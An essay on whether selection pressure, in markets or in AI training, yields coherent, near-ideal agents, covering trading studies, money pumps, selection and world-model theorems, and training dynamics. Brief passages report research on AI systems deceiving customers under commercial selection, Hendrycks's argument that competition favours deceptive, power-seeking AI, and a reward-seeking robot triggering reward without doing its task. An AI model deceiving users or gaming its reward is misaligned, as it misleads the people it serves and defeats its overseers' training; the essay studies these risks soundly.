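The same example shows why newcomers should expect to lose money by trying day trading. The 30 traders together lose $10 a year, an expected lifetime loss of 48 cents for each of the 21 newcomers. Some economists have suggested that people rationally accept early losses to find out whether they have talent. If newcomers have no special reason to think they are talented, that makes sense only if day traders as a group make money, and in Taiwan they didn't.

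Barber and colleagues cannot tell whether the traders were overconfident or simply enjoyed trading. The difference matters for the selection argument because people who trade for fun are paying for a hobby with their losses, and would not necessarily be better off quitting. But they still affect prices, so the market selection hypothesis depends on them running out of money.

That may take a long time. A 2006 abstract by the same researchers as the 2014 paper, quoted by Sewell, contains an estimate that individual investors in Taiwan lost 3.8 percentage points a year by trading. At that rate, a portfolio takes about 18 years to fall to half of what it would have been worth without the trading losses. In the theorems about complete markets, traders can bet all their future income, but a day trader with another job can lose this year's savings and start again with next year's.

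New entrants bring better methods as well as errors. Lucia Foster and other economists reported in 2021 that after a surge of new firms in a US industry, productivity differences between firms widened and productivity growth slowed. In the following period, the differences narrowed and growth picked up. Selection seems to have helped, but only after the new firms had made the industry look less efficient.

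### Whether experience removes a bias

People often want more money to give up an object than they would pay to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. A simple test is to give each person one of two objects of similar value at random and offer a swap. About half should have received the one they like less, so about half should accept.

John List ran this test at a sports-card show with 74 dealers and 74 ordinary visitors, using two pieces of sports memorabilia, and published the results in 2003. About 45 per cent of the dealers swapped, compared with 23 per cent of the visitors. Visitors who were frequent traders behaved much like the dealers. The result became a standard argument that markets teach people to be rational. However, the comparison alone does not show whether trading removes the effect or people without it are more likely to become dealers.

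In *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the "Endowment Effect"*, Engelmann and Hollard (2010) examined what traders learn, distinguishing uncertainty about which object they prefer from uncertainty about trading itself, such as whether the other person is offering a bad deal. In their experiment, some participants had to give up their objects in practice rounds, while others could keep them. Afterwards, those who had been forced to trade swapped about as often as theory predicts, but the others still held on to what they had.

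This helps explain why ordinary experience can fail to correct the bias. People who avoid trading don't get the experience that would show them it is safe.

A much larger test comes from India, where some companies going public allot shares by lottery. Winners and losers are alike on average, and both can trade the shares at the market price once they are listed. Anagol, Balasubramaniam and Ramadorai (2016), in *Endowment Effects in the Field*, studied 1.5 million investors in these lotteries. Winners were significantly more likely than losers to own the shares one month, six months and two years later. The gap was smaller among more experienced investors but remained even for very experienced ones. It also appeared among frequent traders, so forgetting to sell does not fully explain it.

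In *Learning from Noise* (2020), the same authors found that investors who won shares in the lotteries began trading more in other stocks if those shares rose in price, and less if they fell. Winning took no skill, so the profit was not evidence of ability. The authors think the best explanation is that investors treated their luck as if it were. Those who had won several lotteries reacted less, either because they had learned or because the investors who reacted more strongly had dropped out.

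### Orderly markets without rational people

Markets can behave as theory predicts even when individuals do not. Gary Becker argued in 1962 that demand would fall when prices rose even if consumers chose at random. In his model, as described in *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, each consumer is equally likely to choose any combination of goods that uses up their budget exactly.

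Suppose many households each have 100 to spend on bread and butter. Some spend nearly everything on bread and some almost nothing, but they spend 50 on bread on average. The average household therefore buys 25 loaves when a loaf costs 2, and 20 when it costs 2.50. The averages would be the same if every household maximized the number of loaves multiplied by the number of packs of butter, so an economist with only market data could not tell the two cases apart.

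Becker concluded that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational". Sundstrom (2014) cautions that this is true if "rational" means that demand slopes downward, but that it could also mean that the market gives people what they want. If every household in the example would be happiest spending 80 on bread, random choice would still lead them to spend 50 on average.

Israel Kirzner objected that Becker had not really removed rationality from the market. Langlois (2009) recounts in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction* that Becker's consumers take prices as given. Somebody has to change those prices when goods run short or pile up, and Econlib summarizes Kirzner as concluding that at least some people must act with a purpose. The objection is a good one, because Becker explained how buyers respond to a price but not how a market finds the right one.

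Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, let random traders make the prices too. They used a double auction, in which buyers call out bids, sellers call out offers, and a trade happens when a bid meets an offer. Ladley explains that Gode and Sunder compared markets of business students with markets of computer programs. The programs chose their bids and offers at random, except that no buyer could pay more than the good was worth to it and no seller could accept less than its cost. The programs achieved close to 100 per cent of the possible gains from trade.

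For example, suppose two buyers value a loaf at 10 and 6, and two bakers can make one for 2 and 7. The largest total gain is 8, when the first buyer trades with the cheaper baker and the others don't trade. Buyers and bakers meet in random pairs until no more trades are possible. In each meeting, the buyer bids anything from 0 up to their value, the baker asks anything from their cost up to 10, and they trade if the bid is at least as high as the ask.

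The best trade happens first about 56 per cent of the time, because the pair with the most to gain has the widest range of acceptable prices. Otherwise, the first buyer buys from the expensive baker and the second from the cheap one, for gains of 3 and 4. The average total gain is about 7.56, or 94 per cent of the maximum.

But 94 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because even the worst possible result under these rules is 7 out of 8, or 88 per cent. High efficiency also doesn't show that prices are accurate. The textbook price in this market lies between 6 and 7, yet the best trade counts as fully efficient at a price of 2.50 or 9.50. The price matters a great deal to the buyer and the baker, but it only moves money between them.

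### How far the random traders' result extends

*Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicates Gode and Sunder's results and finds that they depend crucially on a market rule that others had overlooked. After each trade, the market cancels all outstanding bids and offers, and everyone draws new ones. A trader who makes a foolish bid therefore gets another chance. In the example, the first buyer and the cheaper baker have a 40 per cent chance of trading if each names one price at random. With five attempts, the chance rises to 92 per cent.

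Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten argued in 1997 that when traders make random offers, average prices come close to the textbook price only if supply and demand are fairly symmetrical. To get close to that price in other markets, they argued, traders need some ability to adjust. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, also describes some important market outcomes as robust to traders' intelligence and others as sensitive to it.

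The result still weakens the selection argument, because people often cite efficient markets as evidence that competition has produced rational traders. Gode and Sunder's programs had no past, learned nothing and faced no competition for survival, yet their market was nearly efficient. An orderly outcome may come from the rules, so finding out whether the participants are rational requires studying the participants themselves. Something must also make traders follow the budget rule. In the experiment, the software did, but in Taiwan nothing stopped people from making trades that lost money on average.

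### Which of the six conditions hold

The condition that some candidates behave better than others holds fairly well among firms and traders. Some plants are far more productive than others in the same industry, and a few day traders make money year after year. But nobody knows how close the best plants and traders are to optimal.

Markets retain successful firms and traders, but only weakly, and copying seems to work even less well. Productive plants survive more often and losing traders quit slightly faster, but the Indian firms had not copied practices that would have paid for themselves within a year. The measure of success is also only partly right. Profit depends on customer loyalty as well as efficiency, and a single lucky share allocation can lead an investor to trade more.

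The evidence casts the most doubt on the condition that there is enough time. The theoretical models implied that market selection could take centuries. The records of firms and traders suggest that waiting may not help, because new differences between firms and new traders appear as the old ones disappear. The plants Syverson studied and Taiwan's day traders may be close to a steady state in which errors stay common.

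These studies hardly test whether the ranking of behaviours stays fixed as the population changes. A 2002 study by List suggests that good behaviour does not always carry over to new cases, even in the card trade, where the endowment effect had disappeared. Buyers who saw only a set of ten good cards offered more than buyers who saw only the same ten with three poor ones added. Professional dealers made this mistake too. They had learned from years of trading to part with what they owned, but not to value a larger set at least as highly as the smaller set it contained.

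## The case that training pressure produces near-ideal AI agents

Developers train an AI system by scoring its attempts at tasks and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If any selection process produces near-ideal agents, training is a good candidate, because it avoids some of the problems that weaken selection among firms and traders. A training algorithm keeps correcting the same system, whereas in Taiwan many losing day traders carried on and newcomers replaced those who quit. A developer can also copy a trained system exactly, while a bakery's rival may copy the oven but miss the pricing rule.

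In a 2008 talk, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that learning and self-improvement will lead almost every sufficiently powerful AI system to the same basic design, whatever its goal and whatever techniques its designers used (*AGI-08 Talk*, transcript, 2009). His main premise was that an agent that doesn't behave as if it maximizes expected utility can lose resources without gaining anything it values.

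Omohundro noted that competitors have a reason to look for such weaknesses, so markets and evolution both push agents towards rationality. But these pressures act only on weaknesses that a competitor is currently exploiting. An AI system that can examine and rewrite itself could also look for weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet, and would have a reason to remove them if doing so didn't take too many resources. The argument therefore goes further for such systems than for firms and animals, where selection doesn't act on untested behaviour.

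### How a money pump works

A money pump is a series of trades that an agent willingly accepts, although it ends up paying for something it could have had for free. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a philosophical study of the subject, gives the example of a professor choosing between three job contracts. A has the most prestige and the lowest salary, C has the least prestige and the highest salary, and B is in between. The professor prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Starting with contract A, the professor pays the dean $20 for each swap:

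| Swap | Contract held afterwards | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| A for C | C | $20 |
| C for B | B | $40 |
| B for A | A | $60 |

The professor is back where they started, $60 poorer, and would willingly go round again.

A professor who knew about all three offers in advance could avoid this. Taking the second swap would lead to the third, and so to contract A at a total cost of $60. The professor would rather have C, so they would stop there after paying $20.

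But a different series of offers gets money even from a professor who plans ahead. The dean first asks for $20 to confirm contract A. If the professor refuses, the dean will offer B, then C if the professor refuses B. A professor who refuses all three offers keeps A for free. At the last offer, the professor would take C over A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and the professor would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and paying $20 for A, so the professor pays.

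Inconsistent attitudes to risk can also cost money. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 9 per cent chance of $5 million to a 10 per cent chance of $1 million. *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on Arbital, a website to which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky contributed, describes how to exploit them. A switch starts at the 10 per cent chance of $1 million, and the person pays a cent to change it to the 9 per cent chance of $5 million. The game then has a 10 per cent chance of continuing. If it does, the options become a certain $1 million and a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, so the person pays another cent to return the switch to its original setting, which they could have kept for free.

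Expected-utility theory follows from four requirements on preferences. *Money-Pump Arguments* finds convincing money pumps against agents that cannot compare some pairs of options, have cyclic preferences, or treat risks inconsistently. Against agents that violate the fourth requirement, continuity, it finds only something close to a money pump. Continuity rules out, for example, treating one good as infinitely more important than another.

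### From exploitable to removed by training

An agent is exploitable if it would lose out when offered certain trades, but training acts only on what the agent actually does. The argument therefore also requires that training remove the behaviour that makes the agent exploitable. This can happen only if the situations in which the agent loses out, or similar ones, occur in training and the losses lower its score. The training algorithm must also be able to find a change that prevents the losses without doing more harm elsewhere.

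In Arbital's version of the cycle, an agent spends $150 on three taxi rides and ends up where it started. Suppose a system scores 1,000 on an average task, and one task in 10,000 includes such a trip, which lowers its score on that task by 150. Removing the fault would raise the average score by 0.015. Making the system 0.01 per cent better at everything would raise it by 0.1, nearly seven times as much. Training might eventually remove the fault, but the pressure to do so would be weak.

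Arbital argues that the pressure can come from several directions and doesn't have to target irrationality itself. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system with rewards, would favour behaviour that avoids the wasted fares. The programmers would not want to pay for pointless taxi rides, and an agent with muddled preferences might notice the waste and change its own behaviour. Arbital concludes that strong and general enough optimization should remove any behaviour that is clearly worse than an easy-to-find alternative.

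This conclusion is about how such an agent would look to people. Perfect coherence takes too much computation for any real agent. For example, an agent might give a theorem a low probability, then give a higher probability to the theorem and a lemma both being true, because the lemma suggested a proof. Arbital claims that people could not predict any large, damaging inconsistency, since anything simple enough for them to predict would also be easy for the agent to find and correct.

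Arbital also lists ways the claim could fail. Some inconsistencies may be harmless and so not worth correcting. A training method might produce a very capable agent but miss one particular kind of inconsistency. Developers might also build a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on huge amounts of computing power and preventing it from modifying itself. Arbital therefore advises developers not to make a system's safety depend on it becoming coherent. The claim is still plausible for waste that is common and easy to see, but weaker for rare situations unless the system can examine itself, as Omohundro expected.

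Training doesn't have to make an agent think in terms of utilities for the agent to act as if it were maximizing them. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) gives the example of a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. An administrator who pays for the transplant when more dialysis machines are needed could save more lives with the same money. One who avoids all such mistakes acts as if a life had a fixed price, even if they would find it offensive to name one. But coherence constrains goals very little, because the administrator could be just as consistent while valuing a child's life at five times a grandparent's.

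### What a selection theorem has to say

In 2021 the researcher John Wentworth, writing as johnswentworth (2021), in *Selection Theorems*, proposed looking for mathematical results that would put such arguments on firmer ground. A selection theorem describes what kinds of agent a selection process will favour in a broad class of environments. The process could be natural selection, competition for profit or the training of AI systems. A useful theorem therefore has to specify the environments, the pressure and the structure that results. Wentworth divides questions about structure into three groups:

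- What are the agent's main parts, such as goals and beliefs, and what mathematical objects represent them?
- What information passes between these parts, and between the agent and its environment?
- How do the parts correspond to the physical system, such as a brain or a computer?

The money-pump theorems partly fit this pattern. The environment offers bets, the pressure works against strategies that another strategy beats, and the resulting agent behaves as if it had probabilities and a utility function. Wentworth considers these theorems a good illustration but thinks neither their assumptions nor their description of the agent fits real agents well.

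One of Wentworth's objections is that an agent with internal state, such as a memory of its current plan, can avoid exploitation without having a single utility function. Suppose a travel assistant changes its plan only if the new one is at least as fast and at least as cheap, and better on one count. It won't swap a fast, expensive plan for a slow, cheap one, or the slow one for the fast one. An agent that was indifferent between the two would give up the slow plan if the fast one became a dollar cheaper, but this assistant would still refuse because the fast plan would still cost more. Nobody can lead it through a series of changes back to its original plan at a loss, since every change it accepts is an improvement. Wentworth describes such agents as having several utility functions, where each change must raise at least one and lower none.

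In a follow-up essay, *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), Wentworth adds that the existing theorems cover only outcomes an agent can bet on. People care about many things they can't bet on, such as whether a friend is truly happy.

Wentworth's essay also suggests research directions that might lead to better theorems. Training finds solutions by gradual adjustment, so it is unlikely to reach a design that fails when its parameters change slightly. It also works from limited samples of the environment, so it should favour designs that can cope with some variation. This could favour agents that plan. For example, a delivery system that checks for closures before working out a route will still work when a road closes, unlike one that memorizes routes.

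### Why capable agents need a model of the world

An agent can be coherent and still have false beliefs, like the baker who misjudged the weather. Other theorems address accuracy by showing that an agent that does well at enough different tasks must have information about how its environment works.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, studied agents that keep doing well when their environment changes. Suppose a café's AI system has the tables brought in whenever the barometer falls. If someone jams the barometer, the system can keep making good decisions only if its behaviour reflects that the weather moves the barometer, and not the other way round. Richens and Everitt proved that any agent with low regret across a large enough set of such changes must have learned an approximate model of what causes what. The model is exact if the agent is optimal.

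Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, kept the environment fixed and varied the goal instead. Their agent sees the whole state of its environment, such as its position on a map, and receives goals with up to n steps. It achieves each goal with a probability at least 1 − f times that of the best possible agent, so f measures how far it falls short. An observer gives the agent goals of the form "do this or that" and notes which option it pursues. If the agent is competent, its choices indicate which option is more likely to succeed. From enough such choices, the observer can estimate the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

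√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − f))).

For an action that works half the time, the largest possible errors are:

| Shortfall f | 11 steps | 101 steps | 1,001 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

Even an agent that is only a tenth as likely as the best one to achieve goals with a thousand steps must therefore have accurate information about its environment. But an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes doesn't need this information. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for one-step goals while its choices reveal nothing about the environment's transition probabilities.

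Rare events are also an exception. When f is 0.1 and there are 101 steps, the theorem's error bound for an event with a probability of 0.001 is about 0.005, or five times the probability. The agent could know almost nothing about that event and still satisfy the bound.

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee covered none of them. The observer's estimates still had a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This suggests that the connection between competence and knowledge holds under weaker conditions than the theorem assumes, at least in small environments.

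### Nayebi's bets

The 2025 theorem assumes an agent that never randomizes, sees everything relevant and meets its performance standard on every goal. Real AI systems often meet none of these conditions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to randomness and partial observation. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, also allows both and requires only low average regret, so the agent may fail badly on some tasks.

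Suppose a robot must push a stuck door 400 times, and the door opens on 30 per cent of pushes. Before it starts, the robot must bet on whether the door will open "at most k" times or "more than k" times. It succeeds if it makes all the pushes and wins the bet. The door will open about 120 times, so "more than k" is almost certain to win when k is 50, and "at most k" when k is 200. A perfect bettor switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches 120. An observer who sees only the bets can therefore divide 120 by 400 and work out that the door opens on about 30 per cent of pushes.

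If the robot randomizes, the observer adds up its probabilities of betting "more than k" for every k from 0 to 400, subtracts ½ and divides by 400. The result is accurate only if the robot usually makes the better bet, and low regret ensures this when one bet is clearly better. Nayebi defines the margin as the distance between a bet's chance of winning and one half. With a margin of 0.25, the better bet wins 75 per cent of the time and the worse one 25 per cent. If the robot makes the worse bet with probability w, its chance of winning is

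0.75 − 0.5w.

Regret here is the shortfall as a fraction of the best possible chance, which is 0.5w/0.75, or two thirds of w. If regret is 0.05, then w is 0.075. With a larger margin, each wrong bet costs more, so w must be smaller still. For any margin m, the formula is

regret = w · 4m/(1 + 2m).

If 0.05 is instead an average over many bets, the limit on w is looser, because the robot could make most of its mistakes where the margin is large. If half the bets have a margin of at least 0.25, the robot's average chance of betting wrong on them is at most 0.15.

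Nayebi then limits the average error of the observer's estimates across all combinations of starting state, action and next state. With 400 trials, a margin of 0.25 and an average regret of 0.05, that error is at most

1.73/√400 + 0.05/(2/3) ≈ 0.087 + 0.075 ≈ 0.16,

plus a small term of order 1/n, where n is the number of trials. The first part allows for values of k near the switching point, where the two bets are almost equally good and regret reveals little. The second allows for wrong bets elsewhere. Using 40,000 trials would reduce the first part to 0.009 but leave the second unchanged.

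An average error of 0.16 is large, and the bound is nearly uninformative in all but the smallest environments. In an environment with 20 states, the probability that an action leads to a given next state averages one in 20. An agent that knew nothing and always bet "at most k" would therefore be right about 95 per cent of the time, and its average regret would be about 0.05. Average regret must be much lower than that for the theorem to imply real knowledge of a large environment. For the partially observed case, Nayebi rules out such uninformative tests by assuming that each of the two answers is clearly right in a fair share of the tests.

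An agent that only partly observes its situation needs memory to keep its regret low. Suppose a robot is in one of two identical corridors. Its charger is on the left with probability 0.75 if it came past the lift, and 0.25 if it came past the stairs. A robot that doesn't remember which way it came has to bet the same way in both corridors, so its regret averages one third across the two whatever it bets. Nayebi's theorem implies that if average regret over pairs of situations like these is 0.05, the robot can confuse the two situations in at most 15 per cent of the tests where the difference matters.

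Such bets show which outcome an agent treats as more likely, but not the probability it assigns. The best bet is the same whether the charger is on the left with probability 0.6 or 0.9. To estimate the probability, Nayebi lets the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, then varies that chance. With ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.005, the typical error in the estimated probability is at most about 0.11.

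*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies a related case, in which nobody tells the agent which task or environment it faces. The agent has to work this out from experience, so its memory must contain any model of the world it needs.

### What a successful agent need not have

These theorems assume an agent that already does well and show what information its behaviour must contain. They don't show that training will produce such an agent. But if training does produce an agent that succeeds on a wide range of long tasks, the theorems give good reason to expect it to make accurate predictions about those tasks. Accurate prediction is a substantial part of what an ideal agent needs, and coherence alone can't provide it.

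We can infer much less from the theorems about what the agent wants, because someone else sets the goal in each test. A robot that knows how often a door opens can use that knowledge to get through the door or to keep others out, and it would make the same bets either way. Even an agent that succeeds at every goal it receives may have no consistent way of choosing between them, and so no single utility function. Richens and colleagues avoid assuming that their agents have rational preferences.

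The theorems also do not cover untested tasks. Nayebi notes that no such theorem can show that an agent must distinguish between situations that the goals never test. An accurate model could help with new tasks, but Richens and colleagues caution that they prove only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. Even a perfect model of what each action leads to may not show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion.

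The case for accurate predictions therefore rests on theorems, but the case for coherent goals still rests mainly on informal arguments from Omohundro and Arbital. *Agency*, a web page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives a cautious version of those arguments, which is that if an agent has preferences, it is probably under some pressure to become more coherent. The theorems about world models don't establish that an agent has preferences.

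### Choosing among finished models

Selection continues after training, because developers choose which models to release and develop further, and customers choose which to use. Dan Hendrycks gives the best-known version of this argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection, and he expects competition between companies and between armed forces to favour systems that take over human roles, deceive people and gain power.

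This second kind of selection could remove faults that training missed, but only those that customers notice. If an AI assistant kept buying circular taxi rides, customers would complain or switch to a competitor, and developers would have a reason to fix it. Developers can also add the customers' cases to the next round of training, so the situations that cause rare mistakes may come up more often in training than in ordinary use.

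Choosing the best performer can also reward luck. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on a public ranking site before releasing its Llama 4 models. If 27 variants were equally good, random error alone would put the best score, on average, about two standard deviations above their true level. A developer that released the top scorer could then advertise a higher score without having a better model.

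Even when luck plays no part, behaviour that wins customers may not serve them well. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained language models to compete for simulated audiences. In their sales experiment, a 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. Figures from simulated customers may not carry over to real markets, but the experiment suggests that commercial selection could bring AI systems closer to the ideal for selling while making their advice to customers less accurate.

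## The case that training does not support the inference

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents, usually go through three stages of training, and each stage rewards something different. In pretraining, a neural network reads a vast amount of text, mostly written by people, and predicts each next token, which is a word or part of a word. If the network gave probability q to the token that came next, its loss is −ln q, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. In fine-tuning, developers train the network on a much smaller set of example answers, using the same loss, or on people's preferences between pairs of answers. In reinforcement learning, the network attempts tasks such as fixing a program, and a test or another model scores the results.

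All three stages change the network by gradient descent. For each parameter, the algorithm estimates whether a slightly higher or lower value would improve the score, then moves the parameter a small step that way. Unlike competition, gradient descent keeps correcting behaviour that is already good enough to survive. For example, a baker who charges 10 for a loaf breaks even, so competition does not force the baker to change the price. But at that price, profit rises at a rate of 4 per unit of price, so gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 would raise the price to 10.40, then to 10.72. After ten steps it would be 11.79, close to the best price of 12.

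### One network instead of a population

Training usually adjusts a single network, whose habits don't hold wealth as traders do or reproduce as organisms do. Training weakens a habit only if some small change to the parameters both weakens it and improves the score.

This affects how fast a rare but better action spreads. Suppose the better action earns D more than the usual one, and a single parameter sets the probability x of choosing it. Under the replicator dynamics, x grows at the rate x(1 − x)D. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, x(1 − x)D is only the rate at which the parameter moves. The effect of the parameter on x is also proportional to x(1 − x), so x grows at the rate x²(1 − x)²D. With D equal to 1, the time needed to reach a probability of one half is:

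| Starting probability | Replicator dynamics | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 13 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 108 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 1,013 |

A larger step size would reduce every figure in the right-hand column, but an action ten times rarer would still take eight or nine times as long. Some algorithms correct for this, and pretraining can make useful actions common enough to reinforce, but an action the network never tries gets no reinforcement.

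Habits in a network also share parameters, so rewarding one can strengthen another that did not contribute to the reward, much as harmful traits in firms spread alongside useful ones. For the same reason, training can remove a fault that no task tested.

### Rewarding human inconsistency

A network's average pretraining loss is lowest when its probabilities match how often people write each token. Any mismatch raises the loss by the relative entropy, which is also the amount by which mistaken beliefs lower a Kelly bettor's growth rate. Pretraining therefore rewards accurate beliefs about text, including text by people who contradict themselves.

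Suppose that 80 per cent of writers recommend an operation when it is described as having a 90 per cent survival rate, but only 50 per cent recommend it when it is described as having a 10 per cent death rate. A network that predicts 80 and 50 per cent has an average loss of 0.597. A network that treats the two descriptions alike and predicts 65 per cent for both has a loss of 0.647. Gradient descent would therefore push the second network towards the writers' inconsistency.

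The network's predictions are correct here, since people do respond this way. The problem arises when developers use the predictions as decisions. A good predictor can also continue a careful statistician's text consistently, so later training may only need to elicit that behaviour.

Fine-tuning on people's comparisons can remove some inconsistencies by accident. Suppose raters prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, 70 to 30 each time. Developers commonly fit a model that gives each answer one score and uses the difference between two scores to predict how often raters prefer one answer to the other. No set of scores can reproduce the cycle, and the best fit gives all three answers the same score. But the same answer can get different scores under two wordings of a question, so the inconsistency about the operation can remain.

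### Inconsistency that no task exploits

Reinforcement learning for language models often includes a penalty for moving away from the earlier network. If training could adjust every choice separately, the best result under this penalty would be

new odds = old odds × exp(D/β),

where D is the extra reward for one option over the other and β is the weight of the penalty. With β at 0.1, an advantage of 0.5 multiplies the odds by 148, and an advantage of 0.001 by only 1.01. If no task rewards one recommendation about the operation more than the other, D is zero. The odds of recommending it then stay at 4 to 1 under one description and 1 to 1 under the other.

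Training that tests choices one at a time may not remove cyclic preferences. The professor with cyclic preferences loses out only by trading through all three contracts and back to the first. A network could face every pair of options in training and never be penalized for the cycle.

A defender can reply that training doesn't adjust each of a real network's choices separately. Penalties for circular taxi rides might also discourage circular contract swaps, because the network may use some of the same parameters for both. That is plausible, but it relies on how networks generalize, not on selection against circular contract swaps.

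### Whether coherence predicts anything

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches doesn't seem to be pursuing any goal, but it is a perfect expected-utility maximizer if its utility function assigns 1 to each twitch it actually makes and 0 to anything else.

*Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will*, an essay that agrees with Shah, gives a more useful example. One trading program might value only profit. Another could get a utility of 1 for copying the first one's legal trades, and for making no trades whenever the first would break the law. The second program is just as coherent, but it passes up illegal profits. The essay also points out that chess programs consider only legal moves, and play far better than people without trying to hack their way out of the game.

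*Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues against Shah. She defines goal-directed behaviour as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

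The best reply is probably that training doesn't reward arbitrary behaviour. A twitching robot would fail almost any task scored on results, so the behaviour that survives training has to be good at producing those results. This reply works fairly well for reinforcement learning but badly for pretraining, which rewards a network for producing the same token a person did, whatever that token leads to. That measure closely resembles the twitching robot's utility function. Shah's point is therefore still logically valid, and the argument for goal-directed AI has to rest on what developers reward.

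Training may still reward outcomes more than following rules. The essay on decision theory notes that a trading firm learns its profit every day, while the justice system takes far longer to establish that a trade was illegal. The essay suggests training a profit-seeker first and then training another system to imitate it within limits, which would very roughly double the cost.

### Agents that leave some options unranked

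The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects to an earlier step. Writers on AI often cite "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that an agent must maximize expected utility or be liable to follow dominated strategies. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley examines the cited theorems and finds none that proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms, but it doesn't involve dominated strategies. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Dutch book arguments, which describe sets of bets that guarantee a loss, constrain an agent's degrees of belief but not its preferences.

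Completeness requires that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Wentworth's travel assistant did neither with its fast and slow plans, so it had a gap in its preferences. Thornley's example of a gap is someone who can't rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album, even with a dollar added to the egg.

Because of the gap, the owner of the egg might swap it for the album, then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, and so lose a dollar without acting against any preference. To prevent this, Thornley proposes that an agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. An owner who has given up the egg would then refuse the egg minus a dollar. If an agent's strict preferences are transitive, and it knows which trades are coming and plans ahead, following this rule never requires it to act against a preference.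 The money pumps that *Money-Pump Arguments* gives for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they don't apply to such an agent either.

A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* replies that Thornley defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly. On a looser definition, a coherence theorem shows that an agent that avoids harming itself in some specified sense has some specified kind of consistency. Many theorems meet this definition, but that doesn't justify the inference to a single utility function. Another commenter says Thornley needs a more compelling case against completeness and against other ways of supporting it.

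The rule requires memory, which is a practical weakness. A system that starts every conversation afresh could give up the egg in one conversation and accept the egg minus a dollar in another. Training could penalize that loss if both trades occurred within one task. But a network could avoid the loss either by remembering what it had turned down or by ranking the egg against the album, and it would get the same score either way.

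### Reward and goals

The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward shapes a network without necessarily becoming its goal. Reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to change the network's parameters. Suppose a warehouse robot gets a reward whenever a parcel reaches the right bin. Training strengthens whatever led to the reward, such as reading labels and heading for bins. A robot that aims to sort parcels would score the same as one that aims to receive reward. They would differ only if they could trigger the reward without sorting anything, which a robot that aims to sort parcels has no reason to do.

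*When is reward ever the optimization target* sets out the dispute between Turner and the writer Gwern Branwen, who argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Branwen's argument is strongest for systems that choose actions by searching for the highest predicted reward, because they use reward when acting as well as when learning. Language models have also been trained on a great deal of text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen their reasoning about it.

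Turner's argument does little to weaken the claim that a trained system behaves as if it maximized reward on the tasks it trained on, since both robots behave that way. But it undermines predictions about new situations, because the same training record is consistent with several goals.

### Whether evolution is a useful comparison

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares see little reason to expect gradient descent to give AI systems the goals that developers intend. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares training to human evolution, which optimized people purely for reproduction yet produced people who are happy to use condoms.

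Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, had already argued that evolution is the wrong comparison for AI training. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Evolution then makes one small change to the species' genes, and what individuals learned is lost when they die, except for what culture passes on. Developers don't train AI systems this way, because it would be extremely wasteful to run billions of learning steps for each change to the learning process and then delete what was learned.

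Pope also argues that people who grow up in a modern city are more like a new training run on different data than like a trained system facing unfamiliar inputs, because people keep learning throughout life. On this view, the gap between human values and reproductive success is little evidence of how one trained network will behave in new cases.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, because some part of the mechanism nearly always differs. Yudkowsky and Soares accept the differences but draw a pessimistic conclusion from them. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, on the book's website, they argue that human love and friendship depended on features of natural selection that gradient descent lacks. Hunter-gatherers had to cooperate, compete and find mates, whereas current AI systems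 imitate text and solve synthetic problems.

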